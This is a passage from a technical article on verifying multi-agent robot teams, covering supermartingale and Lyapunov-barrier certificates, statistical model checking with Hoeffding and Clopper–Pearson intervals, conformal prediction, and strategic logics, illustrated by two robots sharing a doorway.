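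A worst-agent score can understate how often a team fails, because the agents' failures may not coincide. If each of ten agents failed for 1.2% of its memories, the chance that at least one failed could be as high as 12%.

The score can be completely wrong about collisions. Suppose the doorway robots take turns, and each remembers whether it is its turn to go first. Each robot goes in half of its possible memory states and waits in the other half. The robots never collide if their memories always differ, but both go at once in half of all cases if their memories always match.

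RNN-ProVe would give these two teams the same score. If going through an empty doorway counts as acceptable, both teams score 0%, although one often crashes. If it counts as a bad action, both score 50%, although the other team is safe. The teams differ in which memories occur together, and checking the agents separately discards this information.

The training records could include both robots' hidden states from the same moment. RNN-ProVe could then train a classifier on these pairs and count how often both robots choose to go. The classifier would have to learn which combinations of hidden states are possible for the whole team, and the agents could no longer be checked separately in parallel.

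## Proving reach-avoid with certificate functions

A certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state. To prove that a property holds for runs of any length, it is enough to check a few conditions on these numbers, each involving a single state or a single step. In the simplest certificate, the number is never negative and falls by at least one with every step taken from a state outside the goal, so a run that starts in a state with value 12 reaches the goal within 12 steps.

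When the environment is random, the number may sometimes rise, as long as it falls on average. Mathematicians call a quantity whose average never rises a supermartingale. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, use one to prove that a system reaches its target safely with probability at least p. Their function V has to meet four conditions:

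1. V is at least 0 in every state.
2. V is at most 1 in every starting state.
3. V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
4. In every state outside the target where V is below 1/(1 − p), the average value of V one step later is lower by at least a fixed amount ε > 0.

For p = 0.95, the unsafe level is 1/0.05 = 20. The slippery doorway team, which exchanges rooms safely with probability 0.9681, has the following certificate.

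| State | V | Average of V one step later | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *start* | 1 | 0.90 × 0.4 + 0.08 × 1 + 0.02 × 20 = 0.84 | 0.16 |
| *A across* | 0.4 | 0.95 × 0 + 0.04 × 0.4 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.216 | 0.184 |
| *done* | 0 | (target, no condition) | |
| *crash* | 20 | (at the unsafe level, no condition) | |

The proof of 0.95 uses the average of V over many runs from *start*, where each run stops when it arrives or when V reaches 20. This average starts at 1 and never rises. If 6% of the runs reached 20, they alone would contribute 0.06 × 20 = 1.2 to the average, and the other runs could not bring it below that because V is never negative. So at most 5% of runs reach 20. Every unsafe state has a value of at least 20, so at most 5% of runs enter one before arriving.

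The remaining runs must also reach the target eventually. V starts at 1 or less, loses at least ε per step on average and cannot go below zero, so a run lasts at most 1/ε steps on average. The smallest average decrease in V in the table is 0.16, so the limit is 6.25 steps, compared with a true average of 2.1.

The same argument works from any state. From *A across*, where V is 0.4, the chance of reaching 20 is at most 0.4/20, so the team succeeds with probability at least 0.98. The exact probability is 0.9896. The certificate therefore gives a cautious estimate, 1 − V/20, of the probability of success from each state.

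In this example, a suitable V exists for every threshold below the true 0.9681. None exists for 0.99, because the unsafe level is then 100 and the 2% chance of a crash from *start* would contribute 2 to the next average, while V can be at most 1 at *start*.

Žikelić and colleagues also prove a better bound for systems that cannot become unsafe in a single step. Suppose, as in one of their calculations, that V changes by at most 0.5 per step and its average shrinks by at least 1% per step. A run then needs at least 38 steps to climb from 1 to 20, while the average keeps shrinking. The chance of failure is therefore at most 0.99³⁸/20, or about 3.4%, which raises the proven lower bound on the probability of success from 0.95 to 0.966. This doesn't improve the bound for the doorway, because a crash there takes only one step.

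### Learning the function

For continuous positions, V is usually a neural network, and two programs, a learner and a verifier, take turns to produce it. In the loop Lutz and colleagues describe, the learner samples states and trains V to reduce its violations of the conditions. The verifier then divides the state space into small cells and tries to prove the conditions for every state in each cell.

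The verifier can check a whole cell from the value of V at its centre because the rate at which V changes is bounded. If V is 20.3 at the centre of an unsafe cell and changes by at most 5 per metre, it is at least 20.05 everywhere within 5 cm. When the bounds for a cell are too loose to decide whether a condition holds, the verifier splits the cell. When a condition certainly fails in a cell, the verifier returns the cell's states to the learner as counterexamples, and training resumes. The loop ends when every cell passes or time runs out.

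A certificate that passes the check is a proof, but if the search runs out of time, we learn nothing about the policy. In *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried the loop on four systems with two state variables each, and it found no certificate for two of them within ten rounds. Certificates did exist, because a different method found some by using convex optimisation to search for polynomials. That method works only when the dynamics are also polynomial.

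Many versions of the loop also change the policy. Žikelić and colleagues train a policy with ordinary reinforcement learning and then adjust it together with V, so the proof applies to the adjusted policy. To check a team whose policies are already final, an engineer has to freeze them and train only V, which makes a certificate harder to find.

As with boxes, the number of cells grows exponentially with team size. With 100 divisions per variable, one robot on a flat floor needs 10,000 cells, and four robots need 10¹⁶.

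### Safe until arrival, or safe for good

The four conditions prove only the plain until property, so a team that collides after arriving can still have a valid certificate.

Cao and colleagues compare these conditions with several alternatives, one of which uses two functions. The first is at most 1 − p at the start and at least 1 outside the safe set, and its average never rises in the safe set, including the target. The second falls by a fixed amount on average until the system reaches the target. Together they prove that, with probability at least p, the system reaches its target and stays safe forever. Cao and colleagues call this requirement very restrictive, because many systems may leave the safe set once they have finished their task. It is the right requirement for robots that must avoid collisions even after reaching their target.

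The supermartingale conditions also assume that the system can never leave the region on which V is defined. If it could, some next states would have no value, and the average in condition 4 would be undefined. No bounded region satisfies this assumption if wind gusts follow a normal distribution, since a gust can be arbitrarily strong. Cao and colleagues suggest setting V to at least 1/(1 − p) everywhere outside the region, which counts leaving it as a failure.

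Another approach drops this assumption and uses a lower bound h on the probability of success. It requires h to be at least p at the start, at most 0 in unsafe states and at most 1 in the target. Elsewhere in the safe set, h must be at most λ times its average one step later, for some λ slightly below 1. For a single starting state, such an h exists whenever the true probability is strictly above p. It is not known whether this also holds for a whole region of starting states.

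The choice of conditions can affect whether the learner succeeds. On one test system with p = 0.8, a network with two layers of four units could not learn a supermartingale, but one of the same size learned a valid h in 22 seconds. With eight units per layer, networks learned both.

### One certificate for each stage

A task with several stages can have one certificate per stage. Žikelić and colleagues translate a SPECTRL task into a graph whose vertices are regions of states and whose edges are reach-avoid steps between them. Each edge gets its own policy and certificate, and the system switches policies when it enters the next region.

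The algorithm works forwards from the start. For each edge, it searches for the highest probability it can prove and multiplies this by the highest probability already proved for the region where the edge begins. If several routes lead to the same region, it keeps the highest product. It does not extend routes whose product is below the required probability.

Multiplying the stage probabilities gives a low overall bound when there are many stages. Three stages at 0.97 each give 0.97³, or about 0.913, for the whole task. Proving 0.95 for the whole task requires about 0.983 per stage, which raises the unsafe level in each certificate from 20, the level for 0.95, to 59.

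In the experiment, a robot crosses a floor of nine rooms while random noise disturbs every step. The method found no certificate for a single policy that crosses the whole floor. Dividing the task into moves between rooms gave a route of three moves, with certified success probabilities of at least 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, and an overall guarantee of 33%. None of the plotted simulation runs along this route touches a wall, so the true success rate is probably much higher than the certified 33%.

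The product is valid only if each stage's guarantee holds from every state in which the previous stage can end. In the doorway task, the first stage ends when A is on the pressure plate, and B could then be anywhere in its room. Suppose the crossing succeeds with probability 0.97 when B starts at the back of the room, but only 0.60 when B starts beside the doorway. An engineer who certified the crossing only from the back would multiply by 0.97 and might greatly overstate the probability of success.

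One remedy is to certify the second stage from all of B's possible positions, which here gives at most 0.60. The other is to narrow the first target to "A is on the plate and B is at least a metre from the doorway", which makes the first stage harder to complete. If the policies have memory, the second certificate must also cover every hidden state the agents might have at the switch.

Unlike average success rates, bounds that hold from every possible end state give a valid product however often each end state occurs.

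### Two functions for each agent

A single V for a team takes the states of all the agents as input. For the cooperative reach-while-avoid task, Zhou and colleagues instead give each agent two smaller functions. Their models have no randomness and run in continuous time, so the conditions on these functions concern rates of change instead of averages.

Agent i's Lyapunov function Vᵢ measures how far the agent is from finishing. It depends only on the agent's own state, and it is zero at the equilibrium, one chosen point inside the goal, and positive everywhere else. The barrier function hᵢ is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. It depends on the agent's own state and the states of its neighbours, which are the agents within a sensing radius, up to a fixed number.

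If every Vᵢ always had to fall, no robot could back away from a doorway to let another through. The condition therefore allows an agent's value to rise while its neighbours still have far to go:

rate of change of Vᵢ ≤ Σⱼ λᵢⱼ Vⱼ,

where the sum runs over agent i and its current neighbours. The weights λᵢⱼ form a matrix. Weights between different agents cannot be negative, which makes it a Metzler matrix, and all its eigenvalues must have negative real parts, which makes it Hurwitz.

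For the two doorway robots, the conditions could be

rate of V_A ≤ −2V_A + V_B and rate of V_B ≤ V_A − 2V_B.

If V_A = 1 and V_B = 4, V_A may rise at a rate of up to 2, so A can step back while B crosses. But adding the two conditions shows that V_A + V_B changes at a rate of at most −(V_A + V_B), so the total shrinks at least exponentially. Both robots therefore approach their goals, and a permanent standoff is impossible. If the weights were −1 and 2 instead of −2 and 1, the matrix would have a positive eigenvalue and the total could grow. For larger teams, Zhou and colleagues prove that if the matrix is Metzler and Hurwitz, some weighted total of the Vᵢ always shrinks in this way.

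The barrier functions have a similar condition with the inequality reversed. The rate of change of hᵢ must be at least Σⱼ μᵢⱼ hⱼ, again with no negative weights between different agents. If hᵢ falls to zero while all the other values are at least zero, the right-hand side is also at least zero, so hᵢ cannot fall further. Therefore, if every hᵢ starts at zero or above, they all stay at zero or above.

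Each condition involves one agent and its neighbours, so the verifier can check the agents one at a time. Zhou and colleagues use the learner-verifier loop with Marabou, a program that checks neural networks, and add 20 slightly altered copies of each counterexample to the training data. Because the verifier works in discrete time and uses a neural network in place of the true dynamics, each condition must hold with a margin large enough to cover the errors from both.

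### What the experiments measured

In one experiment, three vehicles follow a leader in a line. The followers start with policies from MAPPO, a common multi-agent reinforcement learning algorithm, and the loop then adjusts them. Zhou and colleagues compare the adjusted policies with the originals and with policies trained using a separate certificate for each vehicle.

| Policies | Error in following the desired speed | Average time to collision |
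|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.384 | 27.4 |
| Separate certificates | 0.435 | 24.0 |
| Cooperative certificates | 0.429 | 27.9 |

The cooperative version has the longest average time to collision, but it is only about 2% longer than with the original policies, and the speed error is 12% larger. The paper says the cooperative version significantly outperforms separate certificates on speed error, but the difference is 1.4%, and the table gives no margins of error. Average time to collision is also a poor measure of the closest approach, which matters most for safety.

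In the other experiment, four wheeled robots travel 20 metres in formation past three round obstacles. In simulation, the cooperative policies brought the robots to the goal without a collision. A graph neural network, which represents the relations between agents explicitly, kept the robots at least 0.27 from every obstacle on average, compared with 0.11 for an ordinary network.

### Testing the assumptions

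The convergence theorem covers every starting state, but when a round obstacle stands between a robot and its goal, the reaching and avoiding conditions can't both hold from every safe position. The robot passes the obstacle on the left from some positions and on the right from others. Because the theorem requires the robot's controls to vary continuously with its position, there must be a position in between from which it takes neither route. Zhou and colleagues report verification times only for the vehicles, which drive in a line, so the results with obstacles are evidence from simulation.

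At the equilibrium, every Vᵢ is zero, so the condition with its safety margin requires Vᵢ to be negative one step later, which is impossible. The verifier therefore has to exclude a small region around the equilibrium, and the proof shows only that the agents get close to it. This is enough for the task if the region lies inside the goals and the agents cannot leave the goals afterwards.

The margin also depends on how well the learned model matches the true dynamics. Zhou and colleagues measure the model's error only at grid points, but their proof treats the largest measured error as a bound for every state. If the grid points are 0.1 m apart and the true and learned rates can each change by up to 2 units per metre, the error halfway between two points could be 0.2 larger than any measured value. Adding 0.2 to the margin would fix the proof. For the vehicles, the verifier could avoid the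 problem by using the true equations of motion, which are simple enough to use directly.

Limiting the number of neighbours creates a subtler gap. When another robot comes into range, the input to hᵢ changes abruptly and hᵢ can jump, but the proof assumes that hᵢ changes smoothly. The jump would do no harm if hᵢ were positive in every safe state. The training conditions go further, requiring hᵢ to be at least a fixed positive number in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one, which no continuous function can satisfy where the two regions touch. Any real hᵢ therefore needs a buffer zone between them, where the verifier would have to check separately that hᵢ does not jump below zero.

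### From three vehicles to three hundred

Training and verification from scratch took about 37 minutes for three vehicles and two hours for six, but exceeded the time limit for 30 and 300. Zhou and colleagues therefore reuse the three-vehicle team's policies and certificates for all larger teams, with no further computation.

Their theorem does not justify this. Under the theorem, a second system inherits the certificates of a verified one if each agent in the second system corresponds to a *different* agent in the verified system, with the same dynamics and neighbours. Verifying three vehicles therefore does not cover 300, because there are too few verified vehicles to match each of the 300 to a different one. The theorem transfers guarantees from a large team to a smaller one, although the paper describes the reverse.

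The matrix condition can fail when vehicles are added, even if every vehicle follows the same rule as before. Suppose each vehicle's condition has a weight of −1.5 on its own value and 1 on the values of the vehicles directly ahead and behind. With three vehicles, the largest eigenvalue is −0.09, so the matrix passes. With four, it is 0.12, so the matrix fails.

Reuse can still work in some cases. If each vehicle's condition involves only itself and the vehicle ahead, the eigenvalues are the vehicles' weights on their own values, so the length of the line doesn't matter. In general, an engineer can quickly compute the eigenvalues for all 300 vehicles. The engineer must also confirm that the verified conditions cover every arrangement of neighbours that occurs in the longer line.

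### Recurring tasks and value functions

A patrol has no final target, so it needs a different kind of certificate. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) studies functions that prove a system keeps returning to a target forever with probability 1. Such a function W is never negative. At each step from a state outside the target, it falls on average by at least a fixed amount, and it may rise whenever the system visits the target.

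Reinforcement learning already computes something very similar to a certificate function. A value function gives a policy's expected total future reward from each state, with later rewards counting for less. If the only reward is 1 for each step in the target, the value rises as the next visit approaches, so subtracting it from the largest possible value gives a function that falls.

Suppose robot A steps on the pressure plate every third step, and each step of delay reduces a reward by 10%. The largest possible value is 10. W is 7.01 just after a visit, 6.68 one step later, and 6.31 when the robot is on the plate again. It then returns to 7.01.

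The result extends to all LTL formulas. A program combines the system with an automaton for the formula and computes one W for each of the automaton's acceptance conditions, which have the form "if A happens infinitely often, so does B". Abate and colleagues tested eight formulas on a slippery 20-by-20 grid, each with one policy that satisfies it and one that does not. The certificates passed for all eight good policies and failed for all eight bad ones, and the PRISM model checker gave the same results. One of the bad policies kept patrolling two places safely with probability 0.83.

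A trained team's value estimates usually can't serve as certificates, because they are based on the training reward. An engineer would have to re-evaluate the trained policies with the special reward and then check W. The experiments used exact values for a finite grid. In continuous spaces a network would have to approximate these values, which Abate and colleagues leave to future work. These certificates can only prove that a specification holds with probability 1, so none could exist for safe crossing by the slippery doorway team, which crashes in 3.2% of runs. Abate and colleagues cite other recent certificates that give lower bounds on the probability of satisfying such formulas.

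### When the model changes or is wrong

Lutz and colleagues show how to keep part of a guarantee when conditions change in a known region, for example because someone spills water in one room. Let m be the lowest value of V in that region. By the same argument as before, at most 1/m of runs enter the region before reaching the target. Counting those runs as failures gives a new guarantee of 1 − 1/m, or the old one if that is lower. This holds whatever happens in the region. If m is below 1, the old certificate gives no guarantee.

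In their warehouse example, the guarantee for one move between rooms dropped from 0.88 to 0.70 after a change in another room. They also tested routes across the nine rooms, changing one room at a time. Reusing the old certificates gave an average guarantee of 0.38 for the whole route. Training new ones from scratch gave 0.20 and took about a thousand times as much computation. Training the old certificates further gave the best result, 0.42.

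For a team, the changed region includes every joint state in which at least one robot is in the wet room. If one robot starts there, m is at most 1 and the guarantee no longer holds.

A certificate also tolerates small errors in the model. Suppose that from *start*, the true probability of a crash is 0.008 higher than in the doorway model, and the probability that A crosses is 0.008 lower. The average of V one step later is then 0.997, which is still below 1. If the difference is 0.01 instead, the average is 1.036, and the certificate no longer proves anything.

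*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) gives a general rule for when a certificate that proves arrival with probability 1 remains valid despite errors in the model. The total error in the model's probabilities must be less than the smallest average decrease in the certificate function divided by the function's largest value. The rule is conservative, and in tests on seven small models every certificate remained valid, including three for which the rule gave no guarantee.

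They also consider learning a certificate from observed steps alone, without a model, which is impossible in general. A policy may depend on a rare transition to reach its target, and until that transition occurs, the data look the same as if the target were unreachable. Observing a one-in-a-thousand transition at least once with 95% probability takes about 3,000 attempts, and a one-in-a-million transition takes about three million. Without knowing how rare the transition is, no one can say in advance how many attempts are enough. Learning becomes possible if a lower bound on every nonzero transition probability is known, but the number of samples in their guarantee grows exponentially with the length of the shortest path to the target.

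## Estimating satisfaction from sampled runs

Engineers often have only a simulator that can run the team, or logs of past runs, with no finite model to solve or equations to certify. Each run either satisfies the formula or fails it, so the share of successful runs estimates the team's probability of success. Researchers call this statistical model checking. It works with continuous positions, recurrent networks and random policies because the simulator only has to execute them. The number of runs needed for a given precision doesn't depend on the number of robots, although each run takes longer to simulate with a larger team.

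### From runs to an interval

Before any run, the engineer fixes the policies, the distribution of starting states, the formula and the number of runs. The simulator produces the runs independently. A task automaton marks each run a success or failure, or a program computes the run's STL margin and counts a positive margin as a success. The engineer reports the observed frequency of success and an interval for the true probability.

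Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, use the Hoeffding interval to check whether trained agents meet their temporal goals. After n runs, with confidence 1 − d, the true probability differs from the observed frequency by at most

√( ln(2/d) / (2n) ).

A confidence of 95% means that if many engineers repeated the whole procedure, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true probability. Here d = 0.05, and a half-width of 5 percentage points takes 738 runs. A half-width of 1 point takes 18,445, because an interval five times narrower needs 25 times as many runs.

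The slippery doorway team succeeds with probability 0.968, only 1.8 percentage points above the threshold of 0.95. If the observed frequency equals the true probability, about 5,650 runs are enough to place the team above the threshold. But the observed frequency is below the true probability about half the time, and the confidence interval then includes 0.95. That result is inconclusive and doesn't show that the team fails. An engineer who wants a 90% chance of a clear pass needs about 7,700 runs.

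In one game that Adalat and colleagues tested, an agent had to collect an apple without ever being hit by another player's beam, with probability at least 0.8. It succeeded in 81.7% of runs, but the interval ran from 77.4% to 86.0%, so the test was inconclusive. They used 1,000 runs for each trained team, and resolving a difference of 1.7 points would have taken about 6,400.

The Hoeffding formula gives the same width for every observed frequency, so it requires more runs than necessary when the team nearly always succeeds. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution of the number of successes and always lies inside the Hoeffding interval. For the doorway team, 581 successes in 600 runs put the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson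 interval just above 0.95, so about 600 runs can be enough where the Hoeffding formula needs 5,650.

The calculation is simpler when no run fails. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) gives it, along with a version for tests in which some runs fail. If the true failure rate were ε, the chance of N successes in a row would be (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is just under 5% for ε = 0.01 and N = 299. So if none of 299 runs fails, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%. The Hoeffding interval for the same runs would only limit the rate to about 8%. Supporting the same 1% limit at 95% confidence takes 473 runs if one fails and 628 if two fail.

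The interval in many textbooks, p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed success frequency in n runs, can be badly wrong here. After 50 successes in 50 runs, its width is zero, which puts the team's success rate at exactly 100%. But a team that fails 1% of the time succeeds 50 times in a row about 61% of the time. Budde and colleagues found that many tools use intervals of this kind, which contain the true value less often than their stated confidence level implies.

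They also warn against adding runs until the interval is narrow enough. A lucky streak narrows the interval and ends the test early, so lucky results get reported too often, even with the Clopper–Pearson interval. One sound alternative is to assign part of the allowed error to a pilot batch, use it to calculate how many runs the main test needs, then run exactly that many. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies another alternative, which is to use intervals that stay valid however often the engineer looks at the results.

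In all of these calculations, the sample size is the number of independent runs. Ten robots in one run count as one sample, because one jam at a doorway can delay them all. A hundred logged runs from one afternoon on a freshly mopped floor may be poor evidence of how the robots perform during the rest of the year, and logged runs of an earlier version of the policies don't test the current one.

### Several properties from one set of runs

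A program can evaluate any number of formulas on the same runs, but each interval adds a chance of error. With 18 properties, as in the drone study, and 95% confidence for each, the chance that all 18 intervals are right could be as low as 10%.

The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed error among the properties. For m properties with equal shares, the half-width becomes √( ln(2m/d) / (2n) ). Adalat and colleagues prove that all the intervals then hold simultaneously with confidence 1 − d, even though the properties share their runs. The correction requires modestly more runs. For 18 properties and a half-width of 5 points, the number rises from 738 to 1,316.

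The shares don't have to be equal, as long as the engineer fixes them beforehand. A collision limit that the team barely meets could get 4 percentage points of a 5% allowance, and the properties it satisfies easily could split the remaining point.

When a single run must satisfy all the formulas, the engineer can join them with "and" and test the result as one property, without dividing the error among the formulas.

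### Conformal prediction for margins

A count of successes doesn't show how narrowly each run passed. Conformal prediction uses the margins to find a value that the next run's margin will probably reach. Suppose there are 99 test runs, called calibration runs, each with an STL margin. For 95% probability, the method takes the fifth-smallest margin. If that margin is 0.12 m, the guarantee is that the next run will have a margin of at least 0.12 m with probability at least 95%.

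The argument holds for any distribution of margins. If the next run comes from the same policies, starting distribution and environment as the other 99, its margin is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the margins are put in order. It falls below the limit exactly when it lands in one of the lowest five places, which happens with probability 5%.

The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of calibration runs, as Vlahakis, Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2025) note in *Conformal Data-driven Control of Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems under Collaborative Signal Temporal Logic*. With only 19 calibration runs, the method can give a 95% limit, which is the smallest margin in those runs. But about 38% of such sets produce a limit that future runs reach less than 95% of the time. To be 95% confident that at least 95% of future runs will reach the limit from a particular set, the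 engineer needs at least 59 calibration runs, by the same calculation as for a test without failures.

For a team, the engineer has to choose which quantity to calibrate. Vlahakis and colleagues plan paths for ten simulated agents that must visit regions, avoid obstacles and meet in groups within 100 steps, while random disturbances push them off their planned paths. For each of 100 calibration sequences, the method records the largest weighted deviation in any group, and it takes the 96th-smallest of these values as its limit. Because each recorded value is the largest over all groups, the limit covers every group together without a Bonferroni correction. The planner then requires the planned paths to satisfy the tasks with enough margin to tolerate deviations up to this limit. The method tunes the controllers on a separate set of 100 sequences, because deviations would look too small on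 the data used for tuning.

When a specification allows some agents to fail, the worst agent's error may be the wrong score to use. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, consider missions in which at least four of five robots must track a target accurately throughout. They score each mission by the second-largest of the five robots' errors. If that error stays within the limit, so do the errors of at least four robots. Each mission contributes one score for each type of robot, so the robots within a mission may depend on one another in any way.

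Conformal prediction can also be applied to a run still in progress. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) monitors simulated swarms of five, seven and ten drones. One drone must avoid obstacles and the ground, reach a goal region by step 120, and stay in contact with an observer through the other drones. At step 50, a neural network predicts the rest of the run, from which the monitor computes a predicted margin. The calibration runs show how far such predictions overestimate the true margin. For example, if the overestimate is at most 0.3 in 80% of cases and the predicted margin is 0.5, the monitor reports a lower limit of 0.2. A negative limit can trigger a safety override, as in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026).

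The theorem of Zhao and colleagues guarantees that at most 20% of all monitored runs receive a positive limit and then violate the formula. It does not support their claim that whenever the limit is positive, the run satisfies the formula with at least the promised probability, because the 80% refers to all monitored runs. If only 20% of runs received a positive limit, every one of them could violate the formula without contradicting the theorem, as long as the limits for the other 80% were correct.

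### Rare collisions, short runs and selected teams

A test of n runs with no failures gives little evidence about failures much rarer than one in n. The near collisions that Bak and Tran found in the aircraft system occurred in roughly one of 90,000 random encounters. A test of 299 encounters would miss them 99.7% of the time, and about 270,000 encounters are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

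Searching for failures can take much less computation. Gross and colleagues' method tests starting states where the agents' reward estimates disagree, which it finds with one pass through each network and no simulation. In most of the configurations they tried, it found more failures than random testing or a genetic search alone. It can't detect a disagreement that arises later in the run.

Runs from the selected starting states can help estimate the team's failure rate, but the share of them that fail is not itself an estimate, because those states are not typical. If the method flags 2% of starting states, and 10% of runs from those states end in a collision, they add 0.2 percentage points to the overall collision rate. Estimating how much the other 98% add requires a separate random sample from those states.

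Stopping runs too soon makes a team look less capable than it is, unless unfinished runs are counted separately. If a simulator ends every doorway run after two steps, 85.5% of runs have succeeded, 3.1% have crashed and 11.4% are undecided. The probability of eventual success must therefore lie between 85.5%, if every undecided run fails, and 96.9%, if every one succeeds.

The simulator can end a run early without changing the result only if it detects that the team can no longer succeed. Budde and colleagues point out that this is easy when every dead end is a single state that the system never leaves. It is hard for robots with recurrent networks, because the networks' hidden states may still be changing while the robots look stuck.

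The third common mistake is to use the same runs to choose a team and to test it. Suppose an engineer trains 20 teams, each of which truly succeeds 94% of the time, and tests each one on 500 runs. The best will typically score about 96%, so the engineer may pick a team that seems to meet a 95% threshold although none of the 20 does. Testing the chosen team on fresh runs removes this bias, and Adalat and colleagues do this after selecting a learning method. Fresh runs are also needed when someone adjusts a formula or a deadline after looking at the results.

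Adalat and colleagues trained five teams with each method and reported the average of the five intervals, which describes the method rather than any particular team. In one game about claiming territory, the average success rate was 92.3%. With 1,000 runs per team, the average upper limit should be 4.3 points higher, at 96.6%, but the reported figure is 94.4% because the formula caps each team's limit at 100%. These figures imply that at least one of the five teams scored about 82% or less. The requirement in this game was only 25%, so the verdict doesn't change, but with a stricter requirement, a good average could have hidden a failing team.

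### When real runs differ from the test runs

If the simulator is wrong or the robots start somewhere other than where they did in the sampled runs, more runs only make the estimate more precise for the simulated conditions. A guarantee about the real robots then needs some limit on how much their runs can differ from the simulated ones.

When starting positions change, a ratio can be enough to bound the failure rate. Suppose the tests start robot A in each of ten places equally often, but in the real building it starts in only five of them, again equally often. Each of those starts is now twice as likely as in the tests, so the failure rate can at most double. Cloete and colleagues prove a general version of this rule. The rule gives no guarantee if the robots sometimes start in a place that the tests never used.

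The rule also covers changes in the policy or the environment, but it multiplies the limit on the failure rate once for every step. Even if no outcome becomes more than 1% more likely at any step, the limit grows more than sevenfold over 200 steps. In one experiment, a robot had 21 steps to reach a goal without entering a hazard, and its original policy had a proven limit of 0.9% on its failure rate. When the new policy could make any action up to 1.25 times as likely, the limit rose to about 100%. Tests of the new policies at that level of change supported a limit of about 2.5%.

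In distributionally robust monitoring, Zhao and colleagues assume that the distribution of real runs lies within a distance ε of the distribution of calibration runs, and they give a guarantee that holds for every distribution within that distance. Total variation is one such distance. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the total variation is at most 0.01, a success rate of 0.968 in the simulator implies a success rate of at least 0.958 in reality.

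Small errors at each step add up over a run. A doorway run lasts 2.1 steps on average, so an error of 0.01 in the probabilities at each step can shift the distribution of whole runs by about 0.021. That shift is enough to lower the team's satisfaction probability to 0.947, which is below the threshold.

For the drones, the change was to reduce the intended speed from 6 to 5.9. Even this small change produced an estimated shift of 0.14 for the five-drone swarm. With 500 calibration runs and a target probability of 80%, the ordinary method uses the 401st-smallest prediction error as its allowance, whereas the robust method uses the 471st. In the five-drone tests, the ordinary limits held less often than the target probability. The robust method corrected this by reporting lower margins, but as a result the monitor will sometimes be unable to confirm that a safe run is safe.

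Under total variation, the method gives no useful bound once the shift is as large as the allowed failure probability, so strict requirements tolerate only small shifts. With a shift of 0.14, it can't guarantee 95% satisfaction, or even 86%, however many calibration runs there are.

*Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to the calibration runs that look most like deployment runs, instead of preparing for the worst case. Estimating the weights requires some deployment data, and the result depends on how accurate the estimate is.

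Using a conformal limit can change the runs. If a controller keeps a larger distance because of a calibrated margin, the robots follow new paths that the old calibration runs don't represent. Cherenson and Panagou bound how much such a change in the controller can increase a mission's score and add that bound to the limit.

A bound on the shift is often the weakest part of the argument, because someone has to supply it. Zhao and colleagues treat ε as a setting to choose in practice, but to test their method they estimated it from 500 runs at the new speed. Those runs would also have been enough to calibrate the monitor directly, without assuming anything about the shift. Where real runs are practical, they can replace the simulated ones, and 299 independent real runs without a failure support the 1% limit regardless of errors in the simulator.

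## Guarantees when the other agents change

Every check so far covers one joint policy. If someone retrains a robot, swaps it for another model or loses control of it, the team has a new joint policy, and the old result does not cover it.

Suppose the doorway floor is dry, so actions always work, and one step still covers a whole crossing. An engineer has trained two teams, one in which B waits until A is across and one in which A waits until B is across. Both teams exchange rooms safely on every run, but pairing A from one team with B from the other can fail.

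| A's policy | B's policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| go first | wait for A | safe exchange |
| wait for B | go first | safe exchange |
| go first | go first | crash at the first step |
| wait for B | wait for A | both wait for ever |

B's policy of waiting works only if A goes first and then stays on the far side. If a new version of A turned round and re-entered the doorway just as B set off, the two would collide.

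Stronger requirements can cover some of these changes:

| Question | Condition |
|---|---|
| Can A succeed whatever B does? | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩P≥0.95[¬*crash* U≤20 *goal A*] |
| Does A keep its promise as long as B keeps its own? | ⟨*promise B*⟩ A ⟨*promise A*⟩ |
| Would a robot gain by changing its policy alone? | No, if uᵢ(σ′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(σ) for each robot i and every other policy σ′ᵢ |

In the last row, σ is the joint policy, σ₋ᵢ is σ without robot i's policy, and uᵢ is robot i's payoff, such as its probability of reaching its own goal.

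### Whatever the others do

Strategic logics describe what a group of agents, or coalition, can bring about. In alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G ¬*crash* is true if A has a strategy that prevents a crash however B behaves. In the probabilistic form, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩P≥q[ψ] holds if coalition C can ensure that ψ has probability at least q "regardless of the actions of the other players" (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022, *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making*). PRISM-games, an extension of the PRISM model checker, evaluates these formulas by computing the highest probability that the coalition can guarantee when all the other agents work together against it.

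A hostile partner can easily make a reach-avoid property unattainable. The team's requirement ¬*crash* U *done* needs B to cross, so B can defeat it by staying where it is, and the highest probability of success A can guarantee is 0. If B can stop inside the doorway, it can also keep A from ever reaching its own goal.

If B has to pass straight through, A can do much better. With a deadline of 20 steps, A can enter at a step picked at random, or immediately after B if B crosses first. B can cause a crash only by entering at the same step, which it has a one in twenty chance of guessing, so A gets across safely with probability at least 0.95. No strategy guarantees more, because B can also pick its step at random.

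PRISM-games would find this value by working backwards from the deadline and solving a small game at each stage. With two steps left, A's chances of getting across are:

| | B enters | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A enters | 0 | 1 |
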